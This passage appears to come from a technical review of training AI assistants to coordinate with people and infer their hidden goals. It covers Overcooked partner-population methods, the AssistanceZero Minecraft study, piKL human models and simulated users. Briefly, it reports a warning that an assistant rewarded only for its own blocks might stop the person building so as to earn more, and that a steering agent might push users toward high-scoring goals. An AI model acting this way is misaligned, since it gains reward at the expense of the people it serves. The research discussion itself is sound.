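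The first term rewards accurate predictions, and the second keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve. Afterwards, the program can draw a new code from that curve for each episode and use the decoder to control the partner. A code between those of two known partners should produce a partner whose style of play is between theirs.

Liang and colleagues tested nine agents with 80 people in two kitchens. One was Counter Circuit, and the other was a new kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter, where cooks can make onion or tomato soup and the wrong ingredient can ruin a dish. These were the average scores:

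| Source of the partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, with GAMMA | Multi-strategy Counter, direct | Multi-strategy Counter, with GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| MEP | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Recorded people | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |

"Direct" means the agent trained with the population itself or, in the last row, with a behaviour-cloned partner. GAMMA raised the score in seven of the eight comparisons, although the gain over MEP in Counter Circuit was not significant. Some reported p-values are as small as $10^{-113}$. A sample of 80 people could hardly produce values that small, so the tests probably treated repeated measurements of the same people as independent.

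CoMeDi scored low in the second kitchen because its training partners never used tomatoes. An onion cook and a tomato cook can together fill a pot with a mixture that neither can fix, and CoMeDi's method avoids populations where that happens. GAMMA couldn't generate partners who made tomato soup from recordings that contained none, so its agent also did badly with people.

### Inferring the partner's type during play

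An FCP or GAMMA agent has to learn by itself how to recognise different partners. TALENTS, introduced in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), builds this recognition into the method. Like GAMMA, it compresses recorded play into codes, but it then sorts the codes into clusters, each representing a type of partner, and trains the agent to respond differently to each type.

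During a game, TALENTS keeps a weight $w_c$ for each of the $K$ types. After every partner move it updates the weights in two steps:

$$\tilde w_c \propto w_c\, p(a_t \mid z_c, o_t)^{\eta}, \qquad w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

Here $z_c$ is a code drawn from cluster $c$, $o_t$ is the current observation, and $\eta$ is a learning rate. When $\eta = 1$, the first step is Bayes' rule applied to partner types instead of goals. The second step returns a little weight to every type to allow for a partner who changes strategy.

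Suppose there are two types, and each move is three times as likely under the partner's current type as under the other. After 20 moves, Bayes' rule alone gives odds of about 3.5 billion to one. If the partner then switches type, the agent needs another 20 moves to get back to even odds. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the odds never rise above 19 to 1, and three moves are enough for the agent to favor the new type. This also solves the zero-probability problem that made NOPA's helper discard a person's true goal after one detour.

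Li and colleagues first tested TALENTS with artificial partners that had been rewarded in training for particular habits, such as boiling rice or washing dishes. It averaged 431 points across four kitchens, compared with 323 for GAMMA and 195 for an agent trained directly with a population. But in Forced Coordination, where each cook has a fixed role, it scored 28, while the population-trained agent scored 70. They suspect that an agent prepared for many kinds of partner is at a disadvantage when the job leaves little choice.

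They gathered data from 119 people, then excluded inactive players and those who failed an attention check. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with GAMMA or the population-trained agent. People also rated TALENTS as more fluent and trustworthy than the population-trained agent, though not significantly more so than GAMMA.

Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, divide their agent in a similar way. One part selects a skill based on how the partner has been playing, and another part carries it out. The agent receives a bonus for making each skill distinct.

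### Varying the kitchen instead

All of these agents learn one kitchen at a time. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, went back to plain self-play but changed the kitchen in every episode. Their objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\big[J(\pi_A, \pi_A; m)\big],$$

where $m$ is a kitchen drawn from a large set $\mathcal{M}$. The agent never meets any partner but itself.

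Jha and colleagues use a small game to explain why varying the environment during training helps an agent cooperate with strangers. Two players earn points by standing on different green squares. A self-play pair can settle on "I go up, you go down", which fails when an agent meets a stranger who also learned to go up. If the squares move in every episode, the pair can't rely on that habit. An agent trained with moving squares scored 0.931 with strangers on a layout it had never seen, where perfect play would earn 0.955. An FCP agent, trained with many partners on fixed squares, failed when the squares moved.

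For Overcooked, a program could generate up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ kitchens by varying the positions of pots, ingredients, plates and serving points. After three billion steps of self-play, the agents could work with partners they had not trained with in 100 new kitchens where FCP agents scored nothing.

Eighty people then played in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. The cross-environment agents had trained in neither kitchen, yet they scored higher with people than FCP agents that had trained in the same kitchen ($p < 0.001$). They scored lower than E3T, a single-kitchen method that makes the training partner partly random and teaches the agent to predict its moves, but people rated them better than E3T and collided with them less. Jha and colleagues suggest that adapting to a person who plays badly lowers an agent's score. If so, a kitchen score partly measures how much an agent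 ignores its partner's choices, and is a doubtful way to rank assistants.

The kitchens were also less new to the agents than "held out" implies. The generator reuses the walls of the five standard kitchens, including the two in the human study, and changes what is placed along them, so the agents had already practised in rooms of the same shape.

### Varying both

Jha and colleagues also varied partners and kitchens together by training E3T agents across many kitchens. In the five standard kitchens, these agents averaged 28 points with strangers, compared with 131 for agents trained with varied kitchens alone. The researchers blamed the extra noise from partly random partners and thought larger networks and longer training might be needed.

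Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, successfully combined varied partners with varied environments. Their method, CECP, trains six partners separately by self-play across generated kitchens and saves early, middle and late versions of each. It then freezes these versions and trains a new agent with random partners in random kitchens.

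The agent also has to predict what the game will look like one step later. If $z_t$ is its memory of the game so far, the prediction loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\log p(s_{t+1} \mid z_t, a^A_t),$$

and training maximises the expected return minus a multiple of this loss. The agent knows its own move $a^A_t$, so most of what remains uncertain is the partner's move. To predict well, the memory must hold information about how the partner behaves. Removing the loss clearly lowered the agents' scores with unfamiliar artificial partners. Kuo and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they added prediction to agents that had to seek information.

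Training in varied environments may not be enough to prepare an agent for new partners. In one foraging game, two agents on a grid earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two locations and stay there. Zhang and colleagues tested each method with familiar and unfamiliar partners and locations. Self-play and FCP agents failed when the locations moved. Agents trained with varied locations, but only alongside copies of themselves, coped with new locations. When the partner was also new, they earned about half as much as CECP agents.

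Changing the layout removes habits tied to a particular place, such as "go to the top square", but not habits that work in any layout. For instance, two copies of an agent could always choose the location further to the left, and this rule would fail only with a partner who followed a different one. Shuffling the colours in Hanabi had the same limit.

In the test with people, 73 participants played in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Each played one 200-step game with each of six agents: FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, the cross-environment agent, CECP and PACE, which earns a bonus for identifying its partner. Teams with CECP scored significantly higher than those with any other agent in both kitchens. Participants also rated CECP the most adaptable, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way. This is impressive because four of the other agents had trained in the test kitchens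 and CECP had not, although its generator, too, uses the walls of the standard kitchens.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could tell from the agent's memory whether an artificial partner was an early, middle or late version, and that it became more accurate as the game went on. In games with people, the classifier's estimates loosely matched how much Overcooked experience the players reported. The agent also adapted to its partner's skill. In one situation, it put an onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled. Otherwise, it walked to a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would get made. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the memory captures a partner's broad skill rather than detailed intentions.

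### Partners that avoid a place

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, found a cheaper way to vary partners. Their method picks a game state and penalises the training partner for coming near it:

$$\tilde R = R - \alpha \sum_{\tilde s} \frac{1}{\lVert s_{t+1} - \tilde s \rVert + \epsilon}.$$

The sum runs over the blocked states $\tilde s$, of which there is often only one, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The partner's goal is still to deliver soup, so it finds a way that avoids the blocked state, perhaps by walking the long way round or using the other pot. The agent plays half its games with such partners and half with copies of itself. It receives the normal reward and isn't told what its partner is avoiding.

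Some states are essential, such as picking up a plate, and blocking them would produce a useless partner. The method estimates how much blocking each state lowers the expected score, and gradually shifts towards states where the drop is smaller.

In Counter Circuit, agents from separate training runs averaged 168 points together. The average fell to 38 without the blocked partners and to 69 without the copies. FCP, the best of the other methods, scored 107. The cross-environment agents averaged only 52, although Jha and colleagues had found them better than FCP with strangers. A method's rank can therefore depend on who runs the comparison. Kang and colleagues also tuned their own method separately for each environment.

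Forty people then played in all five standard kitchens. Teams with the state-blocking agent scored highest in every kitchen, had the fewest collisions per soup delivered and received the highest ratings for fluency. The agent needed 30 million training steps, compared with three billion for the cross-environment agents.

Neither this study nor the one by Zhang and colleagues tested the other's method, and they scored games differently, so it is unclear which agent people would do better with. State blocking suits a workplace that engineers can simulate in advance, because it needs far fewer resources there. But a household robot will have to work in kitchens that nobody has simulated, and only CECP trains agents for that.

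A blocked partner is particularly interesting for goal inference because it behaves consistently, more like the commuter who always takes route A than someone who makes random mistakes. Such simulated demonstrators could teach an assistant that a detour may come from habit and reveal nothing about the person's goal, but nobody appears to have tried this with hidden goals.

### Does artificial variety cover human behaviour?

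Zhao and colleagues make the central claim that a more diverse population is more likely to cover most human behaviour. They also prove that if some partner in the population plays almost like a given person, the agent's score with that partner gives a lower bound on its score with the person, but the proof does not establish whether such a partner exists.

The studies with people suggest the claim is at least partly true. FCP, GAMMA, CECP and state blocking all did better with people than earlier methods, and two of the four studies involved more than 75 players. CECP, which had trained only with artificial partners, also predicted people's movements better than chance. Its predictions were more accurate in games where the team scored well, which suggests it predicted skilled players better than struggling ones.

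The measured diversity of a population is a poor predictor of how well the agent trained with it performs. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners in a population differ from one another after subtracting each partner's own randomness, which avoids the weakness in MEP's bonus. Across the standard kitchens, CoMeDi's population scored 0.429, MEP's 0.336, FCP's 0.309 and CECP's 0.299, yet CECP produced the best agent. The measure misses the variety that CECP gets from its many kitchens, but that can't explain why MEP beat CoMeDi with people in both of Liang and colleagues' kitchens. Success may depend on whether partners differ in the ways that people do.

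Recordings of people still help. In Liang and colleagues' study, agents trained with a behaviour-cloned partner scored about twice as much as FCP agents in both kitchens, reversing Strouse and colleagues' result. Liang and colleagues used a smaller FCP population of 24 partners and more human recordings, so each result probably reflects how good the two kinds of partner were. The best agent used both artificial partners and human data. To train it, Liang and colleagues adjusted a GAMMA model, trained on MEP partners, with a small amount of human play and drew partners from the region of codes where people lay. That agent scored 91 in Counter Circuit and 93 in Multi-strategy Counter, compared with 81 and 88 without the human data. The difference in Multi-strategy Counter is small enough to be chance.

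Artificial partners also differ from people in ways that adding more partners won't fix. People in Strouse and colleagues' study spent much of the game standing still, which agents trained by self-play rarely encounter in a partner. People also improve with practice, while a frozen partner does not. Liang and colleagues found that their participants, about half of them new to Overcooked, scored higher in later rounds. Nearly every trained partner also has the same goal of delivering soup. *Hidden-utility self-play*, which Ahmad and colleagues describe briefly, is an exception because it gives partners hidden rewards that represent human biases.

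Sheng and Paleja (2026) argue in *Beyond Partner Diversity* that no population of training partners can cover all human behaviour, and that an agent trained to get along with everyone may become a bland generalist. Their agent estimates which of its training teams the current game most resembles, and in training it earns a bonus for steering the game towards the patterns of higher-scoring teams. They tested it with 30 people, in teams of two people and one agent. Steering is reasonable when everyone shares a goal, such as making soup, but an assistant that doesn't know a person's goal might steer them towards whichever goal scored highest in training.

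### Why the kitchens do not settle goal inference

None of these studies hid the goal from the agent. Strouse and colleagues say that their method needs a known, fixed reward and does not produce agents that infer human preferences in general. The closest test is the Multi-strategy Counter kitchen, where the agent has to work out which soup its partner is making. There, FCP, CoMeDi and MEP agents all scored well below the agent trained with a clone of recorded people, and only GAMMA's version of MEP matched it. But the test covers only one kitchen, and either soup would have earned points.

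Training with varied partners might well help an assistant infer hidden goals. In the earlier fruit game, an assistant that had trained with a partner who stepped towards the right fruit 95 per cent of the time was still 95 per cent sure of lemons after two steps towards lemons and one towards plums. If it had instead trained with three equally common partners, who stepped the right way 95, 80 and 60 per cent of the time, it would have been 71 per cent sure, because those three steps have a probability of 0.106 if the goal is lemons and 0.043 if it is plums. The correct figure for a person who steps the right way 70 per cent of the time is 70 per cent, so training with the varied partners almost removes the overconfidence, even though none of them behaves exactly like that person.

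Variety in how partners signal, however, can make their goals impossible to infer. For example, half the demonstrators might walk towards the fruit they want, while the other half stand in front of the fruit they want the assistant to avoid. A step towards a lemon then fits a lemon-lover of the first kind and a plum-lover of the second equally well. If the two kinds otherwise behave alike, the assistant can only guess which kind it is watching, however long it watches. A method like CoMeDi could produce this population, because demonstrators with opposite signals score badly with each other's assistants.

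This problem hardly arises in Overcooked, because an agent that can predict where its partner will go next can keep out of the way and cook without knowing the partner's goals. An assistant has to know those goals, so engineers training one with a varied population of partners would need to vary skill, pace and route while keeping the link between goals and actions roughly as it is in people. That requires some knowledge of how people behave.

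## Training with models of human behaviour

In a hidden-goal task, a human model acts as the demonstrator, so it must take the goal as an input and supply the action probabilities $\pi_D(a \mid s, \theta)$ that the assistant will learn to interpret. Engineers can get these probabilities from the reward, from recordings of people, or from both.

### Rewards, recordings or both

Engineers can build a reward-maximising model of human behaviour without recordings of people. They give an agent the goal, train it to do the task alone, perhaps add some Boltzmann noise, and treat its moves as human. The resulting partner is usually much too efficient, and its mistakes differ from those people make.

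A model trained by behaviour cloning predicts people well in situations like the recorded ones. But when it plays by itself, a small error can take it into a situation that nobody recorded, where its next error is likely to be larger. If a model had a 1 per cent chance of leaving the recorded situations at each step and never returned, it would have a 63 per cent chance of having left them within 100 steps.

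A clone also copies moves without the planning behind them. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a chess program that imitates players rated 1900 to 1999. It plays clearly below their level, except in very fast games, when people have little time to plan.

Their remedy, known as piKL, starts from the clone's policy $\tau$ and lets a planner improve on it, with a penalty for straying too far. For a single decision, the planner looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

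$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau),$$

where $Q(a)$ is the value of a move and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The solution is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, \exp\big(Q(a)/\lambda\big).$$

If $\tau$ makes every move equally likely, this is the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. A piKL model is therefore roughly a Boltzmann-rational person with human habits added. If the clone chooses move A 80 per cent of the time and move B 20 per cent, but B is worth two points more, the piKL model with $\lambda = 1$ chooses B 65 per cent of the time.

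In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues reach a similar compromise with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many sequences of moves and runs more simulations of moves that the clone favours. Search raised the chess program's accuracy at predicting its target players' moves from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent. With some settings, search beat the clone in more than 90 per cent of games and still predicted people's moves better than the clone did. When the clone had too little influence, accuracy fell to 52.4 per cent.

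### A house the assistant cannot see

Laidlaw and colleagues compared all three kinds of model in a much larger hidden-goal task than the fruit game. A person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break cubes of different materials. The person sees a transparent blueprint of the finished house, but the assistant sees only the person's actions, and the two cannot talk.

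The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. A player can wait, move, break a block or place one. There are more than 20,000 possible actions, but only a few are valid at any moment. People built the houses in an earlier study, and the researchers kept some of them for testing. They estimate that there are over $10^{400}$ possible goals, whereas earlier work on assistance games had fewer than 20.

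Both players receive the reward

$$R = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta),$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of blocks that someone would have to place or break to turn the current world into the goal $\theta$, and $s'$ is the world after both players have moved. A correct change earns a point and a harmful one loses a point. Some help requires little knowledge of the goal, such as digging out a foundation once the person has marked its outline. Decorations require a lot.

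Laidlaw and colleagues fixed the human model, then trained an assistant to respond to it. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study the case where the person and the assistant both learn over many rounds. Their algorithms bring the pair's average reward to at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of what the best pair of policies would earn, and they prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. The shortfall from that 63 per cent shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ rounds, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. The guarantee assumes a person who learns by the paper's algorithm, so it is hard to apply to someone building a house.

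### Why ordinary reinforcement learning failed

The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the goal. When the goal was hidden, it was almost useless. The table gives averages over 1,000 test houses, with a clone playing the person:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the clone placed or broke | Share of house built by assistant |
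|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best of many variants | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

If a right guess earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, an assistant that guesses right with probability $p$ earns $2p - 1$ per block on average, so building raises the average score only when $p$ is above one half. An untrained assistant is nearly always wrong, so its early experience mainly teaches it to leave the blocks alone. Once it stops building, it gets no practice at guessing. The shared reward also depends on the other player's moves, which makes it hard to tell what the assistant's own moves contributed.

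The best PPO variant received reward only for the blocks it placed. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this setup is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

### Separating prediction from action

AssistanceZero, the researchers' own method, extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero's search needs to know what each move leads to and what it earns. Here both depend on the hidden goal, so the network has to estimate them. It reads the history of the game and has four outputs, or heads:

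- the policy head suggests moves for the assistant;
- the value head estimates the reward still to come;
- the goal head gives, for each location, the probability of each block type in the finished house;
- the action head predicts the person's next move.

To choose a move, the search simulates many continuations. In each one it picks a promising move for the assistant, draws a reply from the action head, works out the resulting world and estimates the reward from the goal head. It repeats this until it reaches a situation it has not tried. The value head scores that situation, and the search uses the score to update its estimate for every move that led there. The assistant then favours the moves that the search tried most often.

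The estimated reward accounts for uncertainty about the goal. If the goal head gives an empty location an 80 per cent chance of being stone and a 20 per cent chance of staying empty, placing stone there is worth $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ points. If the chances are 40 per cent stone and 60 per cent empty, the same move is worth $-0.2$, and the assistant does better by waiting or working elsewhere. The search also recalculates the goal probabilities after each simulated human move, because the move is evidence about the goal.

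During training the program reveals the true house, so the goal head learns from a direct answer for every location instead of a noisy score. This cannot fully explain AssistanceZero's success, because adding a similar goal-prediction task to the best PPO assistant reduced its share of the house from 7.2 to 2.8 per cent. PPO never used the predictions to plan. Planning seems to matter mainly during training, since the finished AssistanceZero assistant did just as well using the policy head without search. Without a recurrent network to give it memory, the assistant's contribution fell to about zero.

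### Eight artificial builders

To model human behaviour, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 episodes of five people building houses. In half of them the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. They trained one clone on each half and one on all 18 episodes, then made a piKL model from each clone. The other two human models were trained to maximise reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero.

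They measured prediction by *cross entropy*, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the move a person actually made. Lower is better. The other columns show how much of a house each model finished alone:

| Model | Cross entropy | After 5 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
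| Clone of people building alone | 2.11 | 13% | 30% | 58% |
| Clone of people with a helper | 2.13 | 18% | 40% | 71% |
| Clone of both | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, people building alone | 2.18 | 40% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, people with a helper | 2.25 | 42% | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, both | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

Assuming the usual natural logarithms, the best clone assigned people's moves a typical probability of about 15 per cent. The PPO model assigned them about one in 200,000, a tenth of what a uniform distribution over all 20,000 actions would give. It had learned to put nearly all its probability on an efficient next move that people mostly did not make. An assistant that learns its likelihoods from such a partner will be badly overconfident, like the one in the fruit game.

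The clones predicted people best but built at less than half the human pace for the first ten minutes. The piKL models were slightly less accurate but built at about the same pace as people. The researchers chose the strength of the clone's influence partly to produce that match, so it is less impressive than it looks. After five minutes, the model had finished 60 per cent of the house when the clone had less influence, compared with 36 per cent when it had more.

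Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the reward-maximising models produced the worst. All the partners in this test were artificial, but an assistant that works well with the seven models it wasn't trained with is at least not relying on the peculiarities of its training partner.

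Even the best model of people never chooses a move for what the assistant might learn from it, because its search assumes the other player will stand still. The ideal demonstrator that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe does choose moves this way. The recordings with a helper may have captured some of this behaviour, since people could see what the helper had misunderstood, but nine episodes are little data to learn it from.

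### Sixteen people build houses

To see whether their more complex method was worthwhile, the researchers also trained an assistant the way companies begin training chatbots. They first trained a network to predict the moves in 10,000 episodes generated by the best clone, with the blueprint removed, then trained it further to imitate the recorded expert helper. They tried 540 combinations of settings to make the comparison fair.

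When the piKL model played the person, this imitation-trained assistant built 2.9 per cent of the house and saved the person about four actions out of 245. The AssistanceZero assistant built 26 per cent and saved about 65 actions, but it had the advantage of having trained with that same piKL model. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), on assistants that converse with their users, describes a stricter test in which the assistant's internal model of the user differs from the program that plays the user.

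In an even stricter test, sixteen people each built a house from the test set five times: once for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human helper. The researchers did not tell them which helper they had. On a five-point scale for helpfulness, participants gave the AssistanceZero assistant an average of 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. The 90 per cent confidence intervals extend 0.3 to 0.5 points either way, so the AssistanceZero assistant's lead over the imitation-trained one is clear even with so few people. Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone (one-sided $p < 0.05$).

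This is some of the best evidence that an assistant trained with an artificial person can infer a real person's goal, because the goal was hidden, the houses were new and there were far too many possibilities to memorise. It is weaker evidence for piKL, because no participant built with an assistant that had trained with a plain clone or a reward-maximising model. The evidence that piKL partners are better comes from the simulated tests. The imitation-trained assistant also had only nine episodes of expert help to copy, while AssistanceZero could practise for about eight million simulated steps, so the result partly reflects how much more AssistanceZero can learn from the same few recordings.

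### Learning from corrections

The assistant's response to being corrected impressed participants most. In one example, it built the walls of a house too high. The person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the others.

Nobody programmed this behaviour, but the goal head suggests how it works. Suppose the assistant gives each block in the top row a 70 per cent chance of belonging there. Breaking one is then worth $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ points, so it leaves them. When the person breaks a block, the network can draw on its training, in which its partner rarely broke a block that belonged and walls were mostly level. The probability that each remaining block in the row belongs might then drop to 10 per cent, and breaking it would be worth $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ points.

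DeepMind's sphere-visiting agent could not learn what a correction means from its scripted expert, because the expert never reacted to what the agent did. The piKL model does react, since it earns a point for removing a wrong block, whoever placed it. An assistant can therefore learn what a correction means from a partner that has its own goal and can undo the assistant's work. But if a person broke a block by accident, the assistant might treat it as a correction and remove a row of the wall.

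### Partners with preferences of their own

Researchers can also build human models without recordings. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, invent simulated people with varied preferences. They aim to address a weakness of the partner populations in the previous section, whose members nearly all try to maximise the game's official score. In one Overcooked kitchen, players can make onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are far away, so every partner trained by Fictitious Co-Play learned to cook onions. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent trained with those partners added onions to the pot and made the soup worthless.

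In *hidden-utility self-play* (HSP), each training partner maximises a secret reward

$$R_w(s, a^D, a^A) = w \cdot \phi(s, a^D, a^A),$$

where $\phi$ records events such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and $w$ is a list of randomly chosen weights. One partner might earn ten points for every tomato it picks up, while another loses ten whenever it puts an onion in a pot. The researchers trained 36 such partners, kept the 18 whose behaviour differed most, and added 18 from an ordinary diverse population. The final agent trained with all of them, for the game's official score.

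Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing is optimal under some hidden reward. This result is weaker than it seems, because all ways of playing are equally good if every event is worth zero. Experiments are needed to show whether random weights produce partners who resemble people.

Sixty volunteers took part, 12 in each of five kitchens. They first played freely and ranked four agents by how much each helped, then tried to score as highly as they could. People preferred the HSP agent in every kitchen but Coordination Ring, where they ranked the MEP agent higher. In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, the HSP agent correctly added a tomato to a partly filled tomato pot 1.41 times per game on average, and the other three agents never did. With people who preferred onions, it scored almost as well as the best alternative, 340 points compared with 344. In a kitchen with three pots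 and several recipes, it averaged 383 points and the next best agent 324. The scores were about equal in two of the three onion-only kitchens.

Some of the benefit may come simply from variety, since a partner who scatters dishes over the counters creates the kind of unfamiliar state that Gessler and colleagues blame for most Overcooked failures. Variety would not easily explain the tomato result, because there the agent had to recognise which soup its partner was making.

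HSP also requires someone to list the events that people might care about. The blocked-state partners of Kang and colleagues (2026) can be seen as a later variant of HSP that avoids this step. A penalty for approaching a state is also a hidden preference, and a program can choose which states to penalise.

The important limitation for goal inference is that, in the last stage of training, the agent earns no reward for satisfying its partner's taste. It learned to respect a preference for tomatoes because soup that mixes onions and tomatoes scores zero. If mixed soup had scored well, the agent would have had little reason to notice the preference. Rewarding the agent with $R_w$ instead of the official score would turn the method into an assistance game, in which the agent's goal is to satisfy its partner's taste. Yu and colleagues did not try this.

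### How much human data is enough

HSP used no recordings and AssistanceZero used 18. Whether a few recordings are worth collecting seems to depend on the task and on how engineers use them.

The clearest measurement comes from driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained simulated drivers by self-play with a penalty for straying from a clone, much as in piKL. They varied only the amount of human driving behind the clone, then tested each driver among replayed recordings of real traffic:

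| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Trips completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Half an hour of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and 60 times as much data did not reduce them further. A program that relied on imitation had more at-fault collisions (1.6 per cent) after learning from 52 days of driving. However, the last two columns show that drivers trained with human data left the road more often, and that the share of safe trips hardly changed. These drivers were also much slower, taking 64 steps per trip instead of 38. Other road users would probably welcome the slower driving, but the recorded traffic could not react to it.

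In the card game Hanabi, agents trained with a small amount of human data did worse than an agent trained with none. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* gives researchers 1,858 recorded two-player games and tests their agents with human proxies trained on more than 100,000. In the challenge's first results, off-belief learning, which uses no human data, scored 21.0 points out of 25. An agent trained with a clone of the small data set scored 19.4, and one trained by self-play anchored to such a clone scored 12.8. When the clone came from the full data set, the agent trained with it scored 22.6, almost as much as the proxies scored with each other. That 22.6 is inflated, because the clone and the proxies learned from the same games.

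Half an hour of human data is enough for driving, while nearly two thousand games are too few for Hanabi. One plausible reason is that driving agents need the data only to choose between a few broad habits, such as keeping their distance and giving way, and can learn the rest through self-play. The Hanabi recordings come from a website whose players combine many elaborate conventions, and a clone cannot learn a convention that rarely appears in its training data.

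The results in Overcooked are mixed. Liang and colleagues' clone of human play, built from only 20 to 50 recorded games, was a better training partner than the best artificial population in one kitchen and a worse one in the other. The strong result for Zhang and colleagues (2026) does not settle which kind of partner is better, because none of the five agents they compared with theirs in the human study had trained on human data.

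### The average person and the spread of people

More recordings do not help much if the model blends everyone's behaviour together. Suppose half of all cooks always circle the kitchen clockwise and the rest always go anticlockwise. A clone without memory learns that both directions are equally likely and picks one at random each time. Over five choices, it keeps to one direction, as a real cook would, only one time in 16. An assistant that trains with it will miss people's habits, as the Boltzmann model missed the commuter's.

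Yu and colleagues found signs of this narrowness in the widely used Overcooked clones. They plotted each player's share of the cooking and of the deliveries, and the clones covered only part of the range that people covered.

A clone with memory can do better, because it can use its earlier play to continue in the same style. In the Minecraft study, removing the recurrent memory raised the best clone's cross entropy from 1.89 to 2.13 on recordings of people building alone. But even a clone with memory can only reproduce styles in the recordings, which came from five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before.

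For their best agent, Liang and colleagues divided the work between human and artificial data. They used the human recordings only to adjust GAMMA slightly and to find the average style code $\bar z$ of human players, then drew training partners from

$$z \sim \mathcal{N}(\bar z, I),$$

a bell curve centred on people but as wide as the one for artificial partners. A few recordings can locate the centre fairly well, while estimating the spread would take many more. This is a sensible use of scarce data, but it assumes that people vary around their average in roughly the ways that artificial partners do.

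An assistant that infers goals also needs data on what each recorded person was trying to achieve, because a clone cannot learn $\pi_D(a \mid s, \theta)$ without it. Laidlaw and colleagues could supply this because they had chosen the houses and drawn the blueprints. In traffic recordings, the end of a trip shows the driver's destination. But a recording of somebody tidying a kitchen shows only where they put the plates, not whether they wanted them there or had run out of space.

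## Training with people simulated by language models

A *simulated user* is a language model given written instructions to play a person with a particular goal, often with rules about how much of the goal to reveal. Engineers choose the goal, so they don't have to guess it from a recording.

A user simulated by a language model can answer unexpected questions about tasks nobody has recorded, whereas a script only covers situations its author foresaw, and a model fitted to recorded play can only make moves in the recorded game. In exchange, engineers lose control over the likelihood the assistant learns, which is the probability that a user with a given goal says a given thing. That probability comes from training the language model on the writing of millions of people and then training it to be helpful. Because simulated users mostly talk, the assistant also learns to infer goals more from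 what people say than from what they do.

### A robot that asks which one

*Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (Mi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated user to train a robot that fetches objects in a simulated home. Google's Gemini 3 Flash plays the user, who knows the starting layout and the layout they want but makes a vague request, such as moving an eating utensil from the sink to a desk. The robot may find both chopsticks and a fork at the sink, so it has to ask which one the user means. Gemini's instructions forbid it to reveal where the target is, or to name the target before the robot has reported seeing it.

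The robot's controller first learned to imitate a planner's runs, to which another language model had added questions and answers. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for progress towards the goal layout and for up to three useful questions. This raised its success rate on 65 vague requests in an unfamiliar home from 36.9 to 56.9 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro, with no special training, succeeded on 53.8 per cent, only two tasks fewer.

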